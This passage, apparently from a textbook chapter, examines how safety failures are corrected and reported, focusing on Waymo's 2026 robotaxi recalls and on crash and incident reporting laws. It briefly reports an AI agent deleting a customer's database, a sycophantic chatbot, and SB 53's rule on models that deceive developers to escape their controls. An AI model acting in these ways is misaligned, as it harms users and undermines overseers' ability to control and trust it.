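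In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson blames confirmation bias for much of this kind of failure. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommends that they try to show it is unsafe. In the robotaxi case above, an engineer who wanted to confirm the claim might stage all 600 impacts with standing dummies, while one who wanted to disprove it would start with a dummy lying on the road with one leg raised, because that is roughly the situation Cruise's software misjudged.

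According to Koopman and Widen, UL 4600 also lets whoever writes a safety case define what "safe" means for the system. They warn that companies concerned mainly with compliance will read a standard's definitions in whatever way costs least.

An outside reviewer is the obvious remedy, but American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and do not need federal approval of a safety case. NHTSA (2025) proposed a programme in which applicants would submit independent assessments of their safety cases and of how well they followed industry standards. Formal independence may not be enough. Haddon-Cave found that the defence company QinetiQ, the independent adviser in the Nimrod case, had failed to do its job properly. A reviewer needs access to the raw test results, enough time to repeat some of the tests, and no reason to fear losing the next contract.

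Leveson also found little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Industries that use them differ from those that don't in their technology, regulators and much else, so a simple comparison of accident rates would not show whether safety cases work.

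## What happens after a failure, and who decides when use may resume?

A safety case is partly a forecast, and failures in use show where the forecast was wrong. Somebody must then limit the harm, find the cause, correct it and decide when the system can return to use. Twice in 2026, Waymo resumed normal freeway driving after some of its robotaxis had entered closed roads or lanes, and both times more cars went on to enter them.

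### The corrective-action cycle

In a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), staff open a record for each failure and close it only when they have evidence that the correction worked. The American military had a standard for these systems by 1985.

If a delivery robot drives past a barrier into wet concrete, the incident report should include the robot's software version and position, the objects its software identified, any messages to staff, and sensor recordings from before the mistake. If the robot keeps only its last ten seconds of images, it may already have overwritten the ones from when it passed the barrier.

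The next step is to contain the failure, usually before anyone knows the cause. The company might keep its robots away from roadworks or stop them all. To keep them away, it needs an up-to-date list of roadworks. In either case, it needs to know which robots run the same software.

To find the cause, engineers search the whole fleet's logs for similar events, including cases where a robot passed a barrier after the concrete had set. They also need logs from robots that stopped correctly, for comparison. If most deliveries happen in the evening, for example, it means little that every failure did too.

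The engineers then correct the cause and test the new software for side effects, such as robots that refuse to pass a parked bicycle. Before closing the record, they compare the failure rates before and after the change. They calculate these rates per barrier met, because the number of barriers may have little to do with the miles driven. If the robots had been driving past 3 barriers in every 1,000, they would have an 86 per cent chance of handling the next 50 correctly even if the correction did nothing.

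### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. The table shows what went wrong the following year. The entries up to June come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the counts for October and November come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
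|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo had improved its cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco | Freeway restrictions from 19 May; recall of 3,871 vehicles in June |
| 25 June | Waymo began to resume freeway driving | New software in every car by 29 June |
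| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Narrower operating limits on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more incidents | California's freeway ban on 11 November; recall of 4,488 vehicles on 19 November |

The April and May failures differed slightly. In Phoenix in April, the cars failed to recognise signs for planned roadworks, so better information about closures could help. In May the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A car that gives other hazards too much priority may enter a closed lane even if it has detected the cones.

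Waymo's June software was supposed to correct both problems. It recognized construction zones better, gave them priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures and let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered one. The NHTSA filing of 17 June described the planned improvements only in general terms. Waymo gave these details on 2 July, a week after the cars had begun to return. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to July.

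If there were no incidents between 25 June and 1 October, the new software seemed to work for 14 weeks. At October's rate of roughly one incident every four or five days, there would have been about 21 in that time, so chance is unlikely to explain their absence. More roadworks, a later software change or more freeway driving might explain the difference. Waymo added Austin to its freeway service in September. Incidents also tend to come in groups, because several cars may meet the same badly marked closure on one night.

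### California's freeway ban

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, driving slowly in front of traffic to hold it back. According to Rivers, the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked that too.

California's DMV responded on 11 November by changing Waymo's permit to bar the company from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents came after Waymo's earlier corrections. Waymo suspended its freeway rides in other states the same day but continued testing with trained staff behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all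 driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" and said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Eleven incidents are too few for that to be very reassuring. If a quarter of such incidents ended in a collision, there would still be about a 4 per cent chance of seeing none in 11. The people most at risk are road workers on foot, who rely on drivers to stay out of the closed lane.

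The June update may also have been too narrow to cover the traffic break. It improved the response to emergency vehicles only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so it would not have helped on an ordinary stretch of freeway.

The November recall appears to cover Waymo's whole driverless fleet. At the end of that month, the company was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. This restriction is crude, but it contains the problem whatever the cause turns out to be.

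### Stopped school buses

Waymo had already struggled to prove that a correction worked. Its software had features to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting behind a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. A change elsewhere in the program had made old code dangerous, as with Knight Capital's Power Peg.

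Waymo responded fairly quickly, according to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The first case that Waymo later traced to this behaviour happened on 22 September, engineers found the cause in October after noticing more violations, and the cars received new software between 5 and 17 November. Waymo reported "successful validation" of the change but did not describe the tests. It recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, after the work was complete. American law requires a recall even when the problem has already been fixed, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains, so the date of a recall may have little to do with when the problem was corrected.

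On 1 December, two weeks after the last car received the software, a Waymo passed a school bus in Austin while children were boarding. The school district's police chief said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. More violations followed in January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports another on 25 March.

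At least one of these incidents had a different cause. The NTSB found that on 12 January a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to a question from the car. Testing only the part of the software that Waymo had changed would not have revealed this weakness. Waymo had fixed one reason its cars passed school buses, but the hazard to children remained.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, as it had done after Tesla's Autopilot recall. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported violations happened after the correction, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The correction may still have made violations less frequent, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, and NHTSA announced the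 inquiry 51 weeks later. Even if the correction had cut weekly violations by 80 per cent, slightly more than half would still have come afterwards.

Waymo says it has received no traffic tickets over school buses since March 2026. Part of that period was the summer holiday, when few school buses run. A better measure would be violations per thousand encounters with a stopped school bus, counted the same way before and after the change and including violations that no police officer saw.

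The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. NHTSA asked in an email on 24 November 2025 whether the company had done so (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). It had not, and the police chief complained that Waymo had refused repeated requests to stop (Fox Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, 2025). A pause of a few hours a day would have protected children from both the software fault and the assistant's mistake. Waymo said its cars already performed better than human drivers, but outsiders have not seen the data on school bus encounters needed to judge whether that justified continuing.

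### Flooded roads and a hidden police officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road it could not cross. The company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps the same day, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026) about the resulting recall. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

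In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman groups the floods with the school buses and the construction zones. In all three cases, Waymo kept operating after a quick correction and then had further incidents. Koopman doubts that any company can track all of the world's hazards closely enough for such restrictions to work. He asks how Waymo checks its quick corrections and whether it has made others that the public never heard about. These questions are fair, but three well-known failures don't show how often quick corrections fail, because the successful ones rarely make the news.

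Waymo's second recall of 19 November concerned police hand signals. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes a crash on 8 May at a junction where officers were directing traffic. The car stopped when an officer told it to, but after passing vehicles hid the officer, it moved forward and hit a vehicle coming out from behind an obstruction. The software had stopped acting on an instruction that was still in force. Similarly, Uber's software in Tempe discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions.

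Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The public recall came more than six months after the crash. A useful test of the update would hide the officer for different lengths of time and check that a car doesn't wait forever once the officer has left.

### Evidence before a return

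Waymo could have started testing its fix with the 13 incidents of April and May. In a simulated replay of the recordings, the old software should enter the closed lanes and the new software should not. If the old software also behaves correctly, the simulation is missing something that mattered. Passing this test is only a minimum, since engineers can tune software to 13 known cases without improving it in other situations.

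They would then need new test cases in which cones are missing from a closure, signs face the wrong way, workers' lorries hide the barrier, or a queue of traffic makes the empty lane look faster. Some should combine roadworks with police vehicles. Ideally, staff who did not write the correction would design these tests, for the same reason that Leveson wants the writers of a safety case to try to disprove it.

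After that, the cars could return to real freeways with trained drivers. Suppose cars running the old software had entered 1 in every 100 closures they met. By the rule of three, 3,000 closures without an entry would show with 95 per cent confidence that the new rate was below 1 in 1,000. Fifty supervised cars that each met two closures a night would reach that number in 30 nights. Waymo's freeway restrictions in May and June lasted 37 days, so the company might have had time for such a trial, but its recall filing includes no such figures.

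A careful test driver will take the wheel before the car reaches the cones, so engineers must work out what the car would have done and count a failure if it would probably have entered the closure. The trial would be much less informative if all 3,000 encounters took place at the same 40 roadworks. Drivers should also record every time the car slows sharply for a closure that does not exist, because the update may reduce one hazard but create another.

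The last stage is a gradual return to use, with a stopping rule written in advance. Waymo could have reopened freeways in one city, required a review of every closure its cars encountered, and agreed to withdraw the cars if one entered a closed section. Under that rule, the first incident in October would have ended the trial and prevented the ten that followed.

### Who can keep a system out of use

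In April, May and June, Waymo's own committees decided when to restrict freeway driving and lift the restrictions. Manufacturers do not normally need NHTSA's approval before releasing a software remedy. The agency can ask for more information, investigate whether the remedy worked and, if necessary, order a recall, but the vehicles may stay in use during the investigation.

California's DMV has more direct power because driverless car companies need its permit. It used this power to take Cruise's driverless cars off the road in 2023. Waymo must now show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but the DMV has not publicly said what counts as passing. Agreeing on a standard before the tests begin would make it harder for either side to adjust it to suit the results. The FDA does this when it approves a medical device company's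 plan for future updates.

The DMV has authority only in its own state, so unless another regulator intervenes, Waymo will decide for itself when to resume freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Developers of chatbots and agents can usually make this decision themselves too, as OpenAI did when it withdrew and replaced its sycophantic model.

### Reporting duties

Regulators can intervene only if they learn about failures. NHTSA's standing order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report crashes involving driverless systems or Level 2 driver assistance. After a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the order led to a federal inquiry within days. But it covers only crashes, so companies don't have to report a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything. NHTSA opened its first school-bus inquiry after a media report.

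The table compares the standing order with four other sets of rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most powerful AI models. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's standing order | A crash with the system in use during the last 30 seconds | 5 days for serious crashes, such as those with a death, a hospital visit or an airbag deployment; monthly for minor driverless crashes with over $1,000 of damage | NHTSA | Yes |
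| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread breaches or serious infrastructure disruption | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Not in practice until the high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 or August 2028 |
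| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority in the 24-hour cases | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents similar to those in SB 53 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
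| US medical-device rules | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again | 30 days for manufacturers; 5 working days for some urgent cases | FDA | Yes |

The medical-device rules are the best model for reporting near misses, because they can require a report of a malfunction even when nobody was hurt. A similar rule for robotaxis would have required Waymo to report the first car that entered the roadworks in Phoenix, eight days before five more did. It would also produce many reports, and regulators would need to define "dangerous malfunction" clearly to exclude trivial ones.

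Reporting laws also leave large gaps for AI agents. The Replit agent's deletion of a customer's database would not have triggered any of these five duties, since it injured nobody and did not involve a vehicle, a medical device or a high-risk system. SB 53 does require developers to report one kind of failure even if nobody is injured, in which a model deceives the developer to escape the developer's controls. The duty applies only if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

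Reporting deadlines generally start when a company learns of an event or has good reason to believe it happened, so a company with poor monitoring may report very little while appearing to comply. Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the later search for causes. The provider can still stop the system immediately. If it wants to correct the software quickly, it should first report the incident and preserve the failed version with its logs.

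### What incident databases can show

Public databases collect such reports. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, relies largely on news coverage and groups articles about the same event. The FDA publishes medical-device reports, and NHTSA publishes the crash reports it receives under its standing order. Designers can use these reports to learn how similar systems have failed and write tests for those failures. For example, if ten different companies reported agents deleting the wrong files, a designer would have good reason to check what a new agent can delete.

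Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report of a crash involving a Waymo on a freeway in May 2026. It lists the weather, the damage, the software version and whether the car was inside its operational design domain, but warns that involvement in a crash does not establish fault.

These collections alone are not enough to calculate failure rates. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November, or 94 per cent. If Waymo drove 97 per cent of the miles, its crash rate was about half the other companies' combined rate. If it drove 80 per cent, its rate was nearly four times theirs. Crash counts can also rise even though crash rates fall. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as its fleet grew, while its crashes per million miles fell,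 according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

Databases built from news coverage are also biased, because journalists are more likely to hear about a robotaxi chased by police than about a hospital alert that fails to go off. A rise in reports may reflect more failures, more use or more media interest. Reporting laws could reduce this bias if they also required companies to report usage figures, such as monthly mileage or the number of tasks an agent attempted.

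### Independent investigators

A company investigating its own failure has the best access to the evidence but also the most to lose from an embarrassing conclusion. In American aviation, a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. It does not write the rules or punish anyone, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. Lawyers cannot use the board's own reports as evidence in suits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information from it.

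Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, proposed a "National Algorithms Safety Board" along these lines in 2017. Supporters can point to the NTSB's work on automated cars. In Tempe, it examined Uber's software, staffing and supervision as well as the operator's inattention, and in Austin its inquiry covers a remote assistant's mistake as well as the car's behaviour. An outside investigator can also compare companies. If Waymo's cars miss a certain arrangement of cones, the investigator can ask whether Zoox's do too.

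Pilots, controllers and others in aviation can also report near misses, including their own mistakes, confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details. Those who report receive some protection from penalties, though not for crimes or accidents. Engineers and remote assistants at AI companies could use a similar system to report dangers that have not yet caused a crash.

One of the main objections to investigations like the NTSB's is that they are slow. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects a preliminary report within about 30 days and a final one after 12 to 24 months. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA (2025) began its own school-bus inquiry. At that pace, they would cover more than 100 million miles before the earliest likely final report, and Waymo would have replaced the software several times. Early factual reports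 can help in the meantime, and a regulator can restrict use without waiting for the final report.

Critics can also question how independent such an investigation would be. The NTSB lets companies take part as "parties" because their engineers understand the equipment, and Waymo is a party to its Austin investigation. Investigators depend more on the company when a learned model fails, since they may need its computers and staff just to run the failed version. AI agents also have no common equivalent of an airliner's flight recorders, which survive a crash and record data in a form investigators know. The agents' logs may contain trade secrets or customers' private messages.

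Serious aviation accidents are few enough for a specialist team to study each one. Millions of people use chatbots and agents, so no agency could investigate every wrong answer or deleted file. An AI investigation board would have to choose cases that were severe, that recurred after a supposed fix, or that might reveal something about many systems. It would need the legal power to obtain logs and preserve the failed software, and enough engineers to test a company's explanation. Its recommendations would not bind anyone, so a regulator with the power to restrict use would have to decide when use could resume.
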